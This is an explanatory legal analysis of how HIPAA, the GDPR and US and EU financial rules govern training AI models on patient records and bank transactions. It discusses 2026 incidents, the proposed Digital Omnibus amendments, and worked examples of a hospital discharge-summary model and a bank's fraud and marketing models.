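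In January 2025, HHS published a separate proposal to change HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs how organisations protect electronic PHI. HHS states in the preamble that HIPAA protects PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that an organisation maintains for its work as a provider or plan. The proposed text would require a written inventory of technology that handles PHI, and HHS explained that this would include AI software. It would also make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory in most cases.

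None of this is law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS reclassified the proposal as a long-term action in July and moved the expected date of a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm suspects HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts.

Delay has a limited effect on training data because the Security Rule in force already requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of risks to electronic PHI. A hospital therefore has to include the training copy in that assessment now.

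### Three cases from 2026

Three incidents reported in the autumn of 2026 raise different questions under these rules. In one, a parent filed a federal class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over Abridge, a tool that records visits and drafts notes (WHIO, *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool*, 2026). The complaint alleges that nobody told the family before or during the visit that Abridge was recording.

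The lawsuit also alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that the lawsuit was filed, and courts normally decide class-action status later.

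The allegation about product improvement concerns the limits on business associates. If Abridge trained on identifiable recordings for its own purposes, it would need more than the hospital's operations permission. If its contract allowed it to de-identify the recordings and it did so properly, HIPAA would permit the training without parents' consent. The complaint about secret recording is a separate issue because HIPAA does not generally require consent to record a visit as part of treatment. HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue, so plaintiffs have to rely on other laws. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, describes a Pennsylvania suit alleging violations of the state's wiretapping law.

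Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people involved in its research had entered patient information into AI tools for processing with machine learning (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). They did so without patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The data included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but not patients' names or addresses.

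The researchers in this case would have needed authorisations or a waiver, because the medical record numbers alone would have prevented the files from qualifying as a limited data set. Weill Cornell has suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and found no evidence of unauthorised access. It learned of the incident on 6 September and published its notice 60 days later, on 5 November, which is the longest HIPAA allows for notifying patients of a breach.

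The problem at Johns Hopkins was an employee's choice of tool. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the employee uploaded patient data to an AI tool the institution had not approved. The patients were at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, according to *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool* (Colon, 2026). An unsigned article, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), adds that the file was a spreadsheet with names and medications, and that the hospital asked the tool's operator to delete it.

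HIPAA's rule on disclosure to vendors applies when hospital staff upload patient records to a public chatbot. A public chatbot account normally comes without a business associate agreement, so the upload can be a breach even if the operator never trains on the records. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

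### The hospital group's options

If prompting does not give the hospital group good enough discharge summaries, it could fine-tune a model on its own machines. It can most naturally treat this as healthcare operations, because the summaries are part of its work as a provider and the model is for its own staff. On that basis, it would not need patients' authorisations or a review board's approval.

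Before training, the group should still remove psychotherapy notes and, unless it has suitable consent, records from addiction programmes. It should start with a sample of the 2 million notes, limit access to the engineers who need it, and include the training copy and checkpoints in its security assessment. It should also check its notice of privacy practices, where patients can read how it uses their information, because it is not allowed to use PHI in ways that conflict with the notice.

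If the group's doctors later want to study whether such models reduce errors in hospitals generally, they will need to use one of HIPAA's routes for research. Giving the fine-tuned model to an unrelated hospital would also raise the question of whether sharing the model's weights discloses PHI.

If the group instead hires a vendor to do the fine-tuning, the group can still use the operations route as long as the vendor trains the model only for the group. The business associate agreement should name fine-tuning as a permitted use, and the vendor needs its own agreement with any cloud company that stores the notes. The contract should require the vendor to hand over the weights and delete its copies of the notes and checkpoints when the work ends.

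The vendor may then offer a 20% discount if it can use the notes to improve the product it sells to other hospitals. If the notes are identifiable, this new purpose is outside the group's operations, and the discount could make the disclosure a sale. Signed authorisations that mention the payment would solve both problems, but collecting them for an archive this large is unrealistic. The group could instead let the vendor use de-identified notes, which would avoid both problems under HIPAA as long as the de-identification is sound. It could also refuse the discount and limit the vendor to the work the group hired it to do.

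## When does the GDPR let personal data be used to train a model?

The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and Article 6 lists six. Processing health data or another special category of data also requires an exception under Article 9. A bank can therefore often train a fraud model on its customers' payments without their consent, whereas a hospital training a model on health data usually has to obtain its patients' explicit consent or find a law that permits the training.

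### Two permissions for health data

The six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Legitimate interest is the most flexible because it requires neither the person's agreement nor a specific law. The controller weighs that interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses, and may go ahead unless theirs outweigh it. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, so it is often unavailable to public hospitals.

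Article 9 contains no exception for legitimate interests. If a private clinic could show that a model would save lives, that training it requires real patient notes and that patients would face almost no risk, it would have a good case under Article 6. The training would still be illegal without an Article 9 exception.

Three combinations could realistically cover training on patient records.

| Legal basis | Exception for health data | Main condition |
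|---|---|---|
| Consent, 6(1)(a) | Explicit consent, 9(2)(a) | Each patient agrees and may withdraw |
| Public task, 6(1)(e) | Health care, 9(2)(h), or public health, 9(2)(i) | A law provides for the use (for health care, a contract with a health professional can be enough) |
| Public task or legitimate interests, 6(1)(e) or (f) | Scientific research, 9(2)(j) | A law permits the research, and the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89 |

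Consent must be free, specific and informed, and for health data it must also be explicit, as in a signed statement. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, warn against relying on consent where one side has much more power than the other. A patient waiting for surgery, for example, may not feel free to refuse the hospital. The recitals also let people consent to an area of research when the exact purpose can't yet be described. "Predicting heart disease" might be specific enough, but "improving AI" probably would not be.

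Patients can withdraw consent at any time. Training done before then remains lawful, but the hospital has to leave their records out of later training runs. Like authorisation under HIPAA, consent works best for new patients in a planned study.

The health care exception covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, and it requires the people handling the data to be bound by professional secrecy. It is the GDPR's closest equivalent to HIPAA's permission for healthcare operations. An EU hospital could argue that a model for drafting its own discharge summaries helps it manage its services. The hospital would have to point to a law or contract that covers this use, and show that prompting a general model would not produce good enough summaries.

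The public health exception covers purposes such as controlling epidemics and keeping care, medicines and medical devices safe. It fits well when a public health agency trains a model to spot outbreaks in emergency records, if national law gives the agency that job. A recital says this exception should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes.

Member states may set further conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, so a project that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets hospitals reuse their own treatment records for quality assurance and medical research without consent, under certain conditions. A hospital group with sites in several countries has to check each country's law before it combines records from those sites. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will also let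 public bodies issue permits for the reuse of health data.

### When building a model counts as research

The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and Article 89 adds safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need and pseudonymise the data if the study can still achieve its purpose. If they can reach the same result with data that no longer identify anyone, they must use those data instead.

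The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. A recital favours a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company can do research in the GDPR's sense. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed the subject in its Guidelines 1/2026. The government then chairing the Council of the EU drew on them for a definition it proposed in April 2026. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), lists the main principles:

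- autonomy and independence,
- a contribution to the public interest and to scientific knowledge,
- a systematic method that meets ethical standards, and
- transparent results that others can verify.

The note describes the guidelines as recently adopted, but they may not be final. The EDPB normally adopts a first version for public comment and a final version later, so anyone relying on the guidelines should check which version they have.

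By these criteria, an EU hospital that fine-tunes a model only to save its doctors time is not doing research. It would be doing research if a team wrote a protocol, obtained ethical approval, tested whether the model reduced errors and published the results, including disappointing ones. Applying HIPAA's definition of research to the two projects would give much the same result.

Company projects are harder to classify. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would allow research to serve a commercial interest too, and would let a company withhold some results to protect trade secrets. But a company that publishes neither its methods nor its results would struggle to show that others can verify them. The controller would also have to justify the research label case by case from the objective features of the work, so calling the development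 team a research department would not help.

### The legitimate interest test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how legitimate interest applies to AI. The controller has to pass a three-step test and document its reasoning. The first step is the easiest for the illustrative bank, which wants to train a fraud model on 5 million customers' card transactions.

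A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing an AI system to detect fraud as an example that may qualify. "Using AI to improve our services" would probably be too vague.

**Necessity.** Training must serve the purpose, and the bank must have no less intrusive way to achieve it as effectively. A model trained without personal data is unlikely to work as well, because fraud shows up as a departure from how a particular card is normally used. The bank still has to justify how much data it uses. The model doesn't need customers' names, and it may not need ten years of payments, given that Revolut trained on 25 months of events. The bank should also test whether a model trained on the records of 1 million customers would catch as much fraud as one trained on 5 million.

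The bank then applies the balancing test, weighing its interest against those of its customers. The EDPB warns that using financial data for AI may have a serious impact on people, and the number of customers adds to the risk. A false fraud alarm can also leave someone unable to pay. In the bank's favor, customers benefit when it stops fraud, they have a direct relationship with it, and most would expect it to study past fraud. A sentence in the privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation.

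If the balance is close, the bank can add safeguards, but they count in its favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's suggestions include letting people opt out without giving a reason, and waiting between assembling a training set and using it so that people have time to exercise their rights.

The bank would probably pass this test for its fraud model. It would have a weaker case for using the same transactions to predict which customers might buy a holiday, because customers benefit less from that use and are less likely to expect it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, because the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

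Training a model and later using it may be separate processing activities, each with its own assessment. For example, a bank that has justified training on past payments still has to justify using the model to score new ones.

### Sensitive payments in the bank's data

The EDPB left special category data out of its analysis, although it noted that the prohibition in Article 9 also applies to AI. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can be special category data even if it reveals a sensitive fact only by inference. The prohibition may therefore cover some of the bank's payment records, because some of its 5 million customers pay trade unions, churches or cancer clinics.

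In the Meta case, the court also said that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the prohibition covers the whole dataset, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. On a strict reading, this would cover almost any bank's transaction history.

Card payments contain a code for the merchant's line of business. The bank can use these codes to remove payments to clinics, religious bodies and political organisations before training, or to replace each merchant with a broad category such as "services". Some sensitive payments will still get through, such as a transfer to a doctor's personal account. The fraud model may also lose some accuracy, since criminals can use stolen cards at clinics too. Alternatively, the bank could look for a national law on fraud that meets Article 9's exception for substantial public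 interest.

### Using old records for a new purpose

Hospitals and banks seldom collect records in order to train models. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation prohibits using data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which the controller collected them. Unless the person consents to the new use or a law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one,
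- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned,
- whether the data are sensitive,
- what the new use could mean for those people, and
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Fraud detection is closely linked to running payment accounts, so the bank's plan looks compatible. Selling retailers a model of customers' spending habits would be much harder to defend. A hospital's drafting tool is fairly closely linked to care, but the sensitivity of the notes weighs against compatibility.

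The GDPR treats research more favourably. Article 5 already treats further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. The Council of the EU's June draft would make clear that researchers don't also have to apply the Article 6(4) test. Even when the new purpose is compatible, a hospital still needs an Article 9 exception to use health data. It must also tell patients about the new purpose before the processing starts, unless a GDPR exemption applies.

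### Impact assessments and the right to object

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and lists large-scale use of special category data as an example. An EU hospital planning to train on 2 million notes would therefore have to write one. The bank almost certainly would too, given how many customers it has and how much their payments reveal.

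The assessment describes the planned processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the safeguards against them. For a model, the risks include the extra copies of data that training creates and the chance that the weights retain individual records. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult its data protection authority before processing begins.

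People have a right to object if the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. They must give reasons based on their own situation, and the controller must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that override their interests. In the bank's case, an objection may succeed against training but not against use of the model. The bank can hardly stop checking one customer's payments for fraud, but it would struggle to show a compelling need for her records in a training set of 5 million people.

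Before training, the bank can easily respect a customer's objection by deleting the customer's rows, but afterwards it can only leave the customer out of the next version of the model. This is a practical reason for the waiting period the EDPB suggests.

Objecting to research is somewhat harder, because researchers may continue if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest. Patients who consented don't need the right to object, because they can withdraw their consent.

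### When a processor trains for its own ends

A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it uses the data for its own purpose, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use, so it must have its own legal basis, inform the people the data is about and respond to their objections.

A cloud firm that wanted to use the bank's transactions to improve its own product would find the balancing test harder to pass than the bank would, because the customers have no relationship with the firm. If the bank agrees, it has to justify passing on the data for this second purpose. A firm that goes ahead without the bank's agreement breaks both its contract and the GDPR. Fines for processing without a legal basis can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

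A hospital's vendor faces a greater problem because improving a commercial product does not fit any Article 9 exception well. The vendor would need patients' explicit consent or a genuine research project, and its contract with the hospital cannot replace either. American vendors often solve the equivalent problem under HIPAA by obtaining a right to de-identify the records. This helps less in Europe, where anonymising records is itself processing that requires a legal basis and the standard for anonymity is stricter.

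Unlawful training can also create problems for organisations that later use the model. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation deploying it to have checked that the developer trained it lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. A hospital buying a diagnostic model should therefore ask the vendor which legal basis and Article 9 exception it relied on for training.

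### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two provisions on the legal basis for training. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that legitimate interests can be a basis for developing and operating AI. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover special category data that end up in training sets.

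In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need for Article 88c and asked for more clarity about the scope of the new exception.

The Council of the EU dropped Article 88c in its April 2026 draft. According to its explanatory note, the article would add nothing because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. Several governments also objected to singling out AI in the GDPR, which applies to data regardless of technology. Others worried that the article would favour one legal basis over the rest, or that developers would find its unconditional right to object hard to apply.

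Under this draft, legitimate interest would still have been available for AI under Article 6, so Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated the draft's effect. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed that by June, most of what was left of the Commission's reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals can influence how courts read a law, but they are not binding.

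The Council changed course again in the position it agreed on 21 October. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, a new Article 88bis would let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. It would also make all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, subject to safeguards and the ordinary right to object. Another article covers pseudonymised data.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until the institutions agree, the current GDPR remains in force.

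### Why the new exception would not help a hospital

The Council of the EU would limit the exception for special category data to "incidental and residual" processing. The exception is meant for developers who collect huge amounts of text and cannot find every sensitive detail in it, such as a mention of someone's depression in a forum post. Under the Council's June draft, developers would have to take measures to avoid such data and remove any they found. If removal were impossible or took a manifestly disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Cornelißen describes much the same duties in the October position.

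A hospital that trains a model on clinical notes needs the health data in them. A recital in the June draft says that the exception does not apply where special category data are necessary for the purpose, and refers controllers to the existing exceptions. The hospital's realistic options under the Omnibus would therefore still be consent, health care, public health and research. The main improvement would be a clearer definition of research.

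The bank has more to gain, because detecting fraud doesn't require knowing that a customer pays union dues. Union payments that remain after careful filtering could therefore count as incidental, though the bank would still have to remove any it later found.

### Is an article on AI worth having?

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the German law firm Noerr, welcomes Article 88c in principle because it would reduce doubts about the legal basis for training. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, calls the proposals welcome clarifications rather than a fundamental change of policy. Denmark complained in *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c.

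It is often unclear when the GDPR lets personal data be used to train a model. National authorities had no common position when the Irish regulator asked for the EDPB's opinion in 2024, and the opinion leaves most questions to case-by-case assessment. Adding an article on AI to the GDPR would remove little of this uncertainty. It would confirm that developing AI can serve a legitimate interest, which the EDPB already accepts for fraud detection, but a bank would still have to work out how many records it needs and whether its customers' interests outweigh its own.

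In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the article would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, even for data that users entered decades ago and for people who were never a company's customers. Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because the test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. If that is right, a company could still fail that test, and the training would be unlawful. The risk is that regulators and courts come to treat the article's explicit mention of AI as a reason to find in a company's favour.

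noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. It points out that the right to object applies to legitimate interests anyway, so repeating it adds no protection there. The Commission's version would have let people object without giving a reason, which would have protected them better than the Council's.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's first draft in March for keeping the definition of personal data (*Assessment of the first draft* (2026)). But it argued in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the remaining changes could weaken safeguards in practice, and that rejecting the whole package was the safest course. Rejection would prevent any weakening of the GDPR, but companies could still train on personal data, because they can already rely on legitimate interests. It would also discard the common definition of research, which could help hospitals whose projects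 cross borders.

### Checking a model for bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. For example, a bank might need to know customers' ethnic origin to find out whether its lending model wrongly rejects one group more often than others. It must first establish that it could not do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

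The Council adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and they took effect in July. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council had asked during the negotiations to restore the "strict necessity" standard for bias correction. Organisations would be wise to plan for that standard.

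The 2024 text also requires the provider to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A hospital could use the permission to check whether a high-risk diagnostic model works equally well for patients of different ethnic origins, but not to assemble the records used to train it.

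## What other rules bind banks, insurers and payment firms?

HIPAA mostly does not apply to banks, and the GDPR does not list financial data as special category data. But financial firms also have their own rules to follow. These rules generally restrict fraud detection less than marketing, so a bank may be allowed to use its customers' payments to train a fraud detection model but not a marketing model.

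### Where HIPAA stops

Section 1179 of the Social Security Act exempts financial institutions from HIPAA when they authorise, process, clear, bill or collect payments, including payments for health care (reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Processing Payment Transactions by Financial Institutions*). An American bank can therefore record that a customer paid a cancer clinic $400 on 3 March without becoming a business associate.

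The exemption depends on what the bank is doing. The law firm Vorys explains that a bank may become a business associate if it does more for a hospital than process payments, such as managing the hospital's unpaid bills. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2015), which advises HHS, recommended a business associate agreement whenever the exemption was in doubt, and complained that HHS had not clarified the exemption's limits. Files for managing unpaid bills may list patients and their treatments, so a bank should keep them out of its training data unless its agreement with the hospital permits the use.

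HIPAA does not cover life and car insurers, but the financial privacy rules described below do.

### What a payment can reveal

The EU Court of Justice ruled on inferred data in 2022, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. Lithuania published the declarations online with the names of the heads' partners. The court held that this counted as processing special category data because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, a partner's name could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation. A monthly transfer to a church or trade union is at least as revealing.

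Many payments are weaker evidence of a person's health. In 2024 the court held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else. A card record of the same purchase shows only the pharmacy and the total, not whether the customer bought medicine or shampoo, so it is less clear that the record is health data.

*Input to the consultation on the EDPB guidelines* (2020), an industry reply, argued that whether processing involves health data should depend on its purpose and context. On that view, a fraud model that uses a clinic's name only to spot unusual spending would not be processing health data. The court's 2023 Meta ruling, C-252/21, makes this argument hard to defend. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the company is trying to learn the sensitive fact, and whether or not the inference is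 correct. The ruling can also extend the prohibition to a whole dataset of mixed data, so a bank can't avoid the prohibition just because most of its payments reveal nothing sensitive.

According to Timelex's *EDPB clarifies interplay between GDPR and PSD2*, the EDPB sees explicit consent and substantial public interest as the two exceptions that could cover sensitive payment data. If neither applies, a firm should use technical measures to prevent the processing of that data.

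### American limits on sharing customer data

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal privacy law for American financial institutions, including insurers and many payment firms. It restricts what they disclose to unaffiliated companies but places few limits on how they use their own records. The Act does not require a US bank to ask its customers before training a fraud or marketing model in-house.

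Before disclosing customers' nonpublic personal information to an outside company, a bank must normally tell them and give them a chance to opt out. The U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information* contains two exceptions that matter for training:

- A bank may give data to a company that performs services for it, including marketing the bank's own products, if it tells customers and the contract requires confidentiality.
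- Disclosures to service an account, prevent fraud or carry out required risk control need neither a notice nor an opt-out.

The recipient may not pass the data to another unaffiliated company unless the bank could lawfully have done so itself. If it received the data under the fraud or servicing exception, federal regulations also limit its use of the data to that activity. A fraud vendor therefore can't train an advertising product on a bank's transactions. It has a better argument for using them to improve the fraud product it sells to other banks, because the exception covers preventing fraud in general.

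The Act also generally bars banks from giving account numbers to outside companies for marketing. Engineers preparing a marketing dataset for a vendor should replace the account numbers with random identifiers.

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule sets security duties under the same Act for non-bank financial firms, such as payment companies and mortgage brokers. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own supervisors. The rule requires firms to know where they hold customer information, limit access to it, encrypt it and check their suppliers' security. They must dispose of the information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legitimate business or legal reason to keep it. A copy of customer data made for AI training and forgotten on an engineer's server could breach several of these duties.

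### When American credit reporting law applies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs consumer reports. These are communications from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, that bear on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life and help someone decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. Anyone who obtains a report needs a purpose the Act permits.

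A bank's information about its own dealings with a customer is not a consumer report, so these rules do not cover a training set of the bank's own card transactions. They apply if the bank adds credit bureau files, because it will have obtained each file for a purpose such as deciding on a loan, and the Act does not list model development as a permitted purpose. Lenders often build their models on samples that the bureaus supply without names.

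A model's output can also be a consumer report. A company that trains a model on several lenders' records and regularly sells them scores about named people is probably a consumer reporting agency. It must then follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and investigate when people dispute what it reports. The Act may also cover a fraud score if the buyer uses it to refuse someone an account.

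The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally prohibits lenders from using medical information to decide who gets credit, and it defines medical information to include information about payments for health care. Regulations allow some uses, such as treating a hospital debt like any other debt. A model that had learned to associate payments to cancer clinics with default would be hard to justify under those exceptions.

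### European secrecy and payment rules

National law governs bank secrecy in the EU. In Germany the duty comes mainly from the bank's contract with the customer, while in Luxembourg breaching it can be a crime. Secrecy matters most when records leave the bank, because a bank with a legal basis under the GDPR for sending transactions to an AI vendor must still meet its secrecy duty.

The second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2) opened customers' bank accounts to two types of service. Account information services show a customer's accounts at several banks in one app, and payment initiation services start payments from an account at another bank. Both may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020) conclude that any other purpose requires either the customer's consent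 or a law that provides for it. A budgeting app therefore can't justify training a model to sell loans by arguing that this purpose is compatible with budgeting.

The consultation reply argued that PSD2 should not remove the GDPR's ordinary compatibility test, but the EDPB kept its strict reading in the final guidelines. The EDPB also considered people who appear in an account without being the app's customers, such as a friend who repaid the customer for dinner. Timelex reports that the app may use these people's data for a new purpose only if the law requires it, because the app has no practical way to ask for their consent.

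These two limits do not apply to a bank's use of data from the accounts its customers hold with it. But if the bank's app also shows accounts held elsewhere, the bank has to keep transactions from those accounts out of its training data.

PSD2 is more permissive about fraud. It requires member states to permit the processing that payment firms need to prevent, investigate and detect it. A new Payment Services Regulation would make this processing mandatory. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), firms would have to screen each payment before executing it, by analysing earlier payments. A firm that failed to do so would be liable for the payer's losses.

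The text allows the payer's bank to use only listed data, including the payer's usual behaviour, the account history, the device and the payee. The bank could not add a customer's social media posts, for example. It could keep the data no longer than necessary, and for at most five years after the customer leaves.

Article 80 of the text would let payment firms process special category data where necessary to provide payment services or comply with the Regulation. This would solve much of the fraud model's problem with sensitive payments. In an opinion on the original proposal, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2023) wanted the law to connect each category of data to the public interest it serves. Article 80 still refers to special categories as a group, so it does not resolve that objection.

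None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but the European Parliament still has to vote on it. According to IAPP's *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*, the rules are expected to apply about 21 months after they enter into force, which now means late 2028 at the earliest.

### Outside technology suppliers

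The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025. It makes them responsible for the risks of the technology services they buy. They must keep a register of their contracts for these services, and each contract must state where the supplier processes and stores data and how the firm can recover the data if the supplier fails.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the firm and its supervisors inspect the supplier, and the firm needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Screening payments for fraud would probably count as such a function, but choosing who receives an advertisement probably would not. Leaving is particularly difficult for a bank that fine-tunes a vendor's closed model, because the bank can recover its training data when the contract ends but may have no right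 to the weights, which would leave it without a working model.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. Systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance are also high-risk.

The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that July's amendments to the Act postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, as 2 December 2027.

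A bank that builds its own scoring model will then have to document the system, arrange human oversight and show that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

A separate directive on consumer credit was due to apply from 20 November 2026. It bars lenders from using special category data to assess whether a consumer can repay. An EU lender therefore has a reason to remove payments to clinics and unions from its credit model, even if a GDPR exception would let it use them.

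### What supervisors expect of a model

Bank supervisors want banks to understand their models and catch errors, a practice called model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the main American guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, on 17 April 2026. Two other federal bank supervisors issued the same guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and anti-money-laundering models.

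Under SR 26-2, developers should begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose and document how they selected the data. Validation, usually before first use, examines the model's design and compares its predictions with actual outcomes. People with enough independence and authority to force changes should challenge the work. A bank that buys a model should try to understand the data behind it, though the vendor may withhold that data.

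The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it is not entirely clear whether it covers fraud-scoring models that learn from payments much as a language model learns from text. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says the supervisors plan to request information about AI models, including the excluded types.

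EU law is stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank needs. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document these models and to estimate the probability of default using at least one data source that covers at least five years.

These expectations can conflict with privacy law. A validator who finds an error in a three-year-old model may want to rebuild it from the same records. The GDPR requires the bank to keep only the data it needs, delete them when they are no longer needed, and honour valid requests for erasure. Once the bank deletes some customers' records, it can no longer reproduce the model exactly.

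Banks can partly avoid this conflict because they can document training data without keeping all of it. SR 26-2 does not require them to preserve every training row. A bank can permanently keep the query that selected the data, the field definitions, the row count and the test results. It can also keep a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The bank can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches the original, but not to recreate a deleted file.

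The bank could keep a pseudonymised copy of the rows themselves, open only to validators, until a new version replaces the model. If it has to erase a customer's data before then, it can record how many rows it removed and repeat the main tests. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that a bank needs to meet a legal obligation. The capital rules can create such an obligation, but expressly non-binding American guidance can't justify an EU bank's refusal to erase data.

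### One dataset, two models

The illustrative EU bank could train two models on its 5 million customers' transactions, one to score payments for fraud and one to predict which customers might buy travel insurance.

| Issue | Fraud model | Marketing model |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Probably lawful as a legitimate interest | Possible for ordinary data, but harder to justify |
| Payments that reveal health or beliefs | Filter out, unless national law permits their use | Filter out, or obtain explicit consent |
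| A customer objects | The bank may refuse if it has compelling reasons | The bank must stop |
| High-risk under the AI Act | No | No, unless it assesses creditworthiness |

Under the GDPR's recitals, direct marketing can be a legitimate interest, so the bank does not automatically need consent for the second model. But customers have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including related profiling. That right plausibly covers training a marketing model as well as using one.

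Sensitive payments are also a more lasting problem for marketing than for fraud detection. Article 80 of the planned Payment Services Regulation would help the fraud model because the bank would have a duty to detect fraud, but selling insurance is neither a payment service nor a duty under that Regulation. Sensitive payments may also be among the most useful data for marketing. For instance, regular payments to a kidney clinic could help predict who wants medical cover abroad.

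To prevent money laundering, EU rules require banks to collect certain details about who sends and receives transfers. A 2015 regulation, whose retained British text appears in *Information, Data Protection and Record-Retention*, prohibits using data processed under those rules for commercial purposes, and the EU regulation that replaced it keeps the ban. A bank therefore has to leave such data out of a marketing model.

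Consent is a realistic option for marketing. If 1 million customers agree, the bank can train on their payment data, and if they are not representative of all customers, the worst result is some badly targeted advertising. Consent would work poorly for fraud detection, because people who use their accounts for fraud have a strong reason to refuse.

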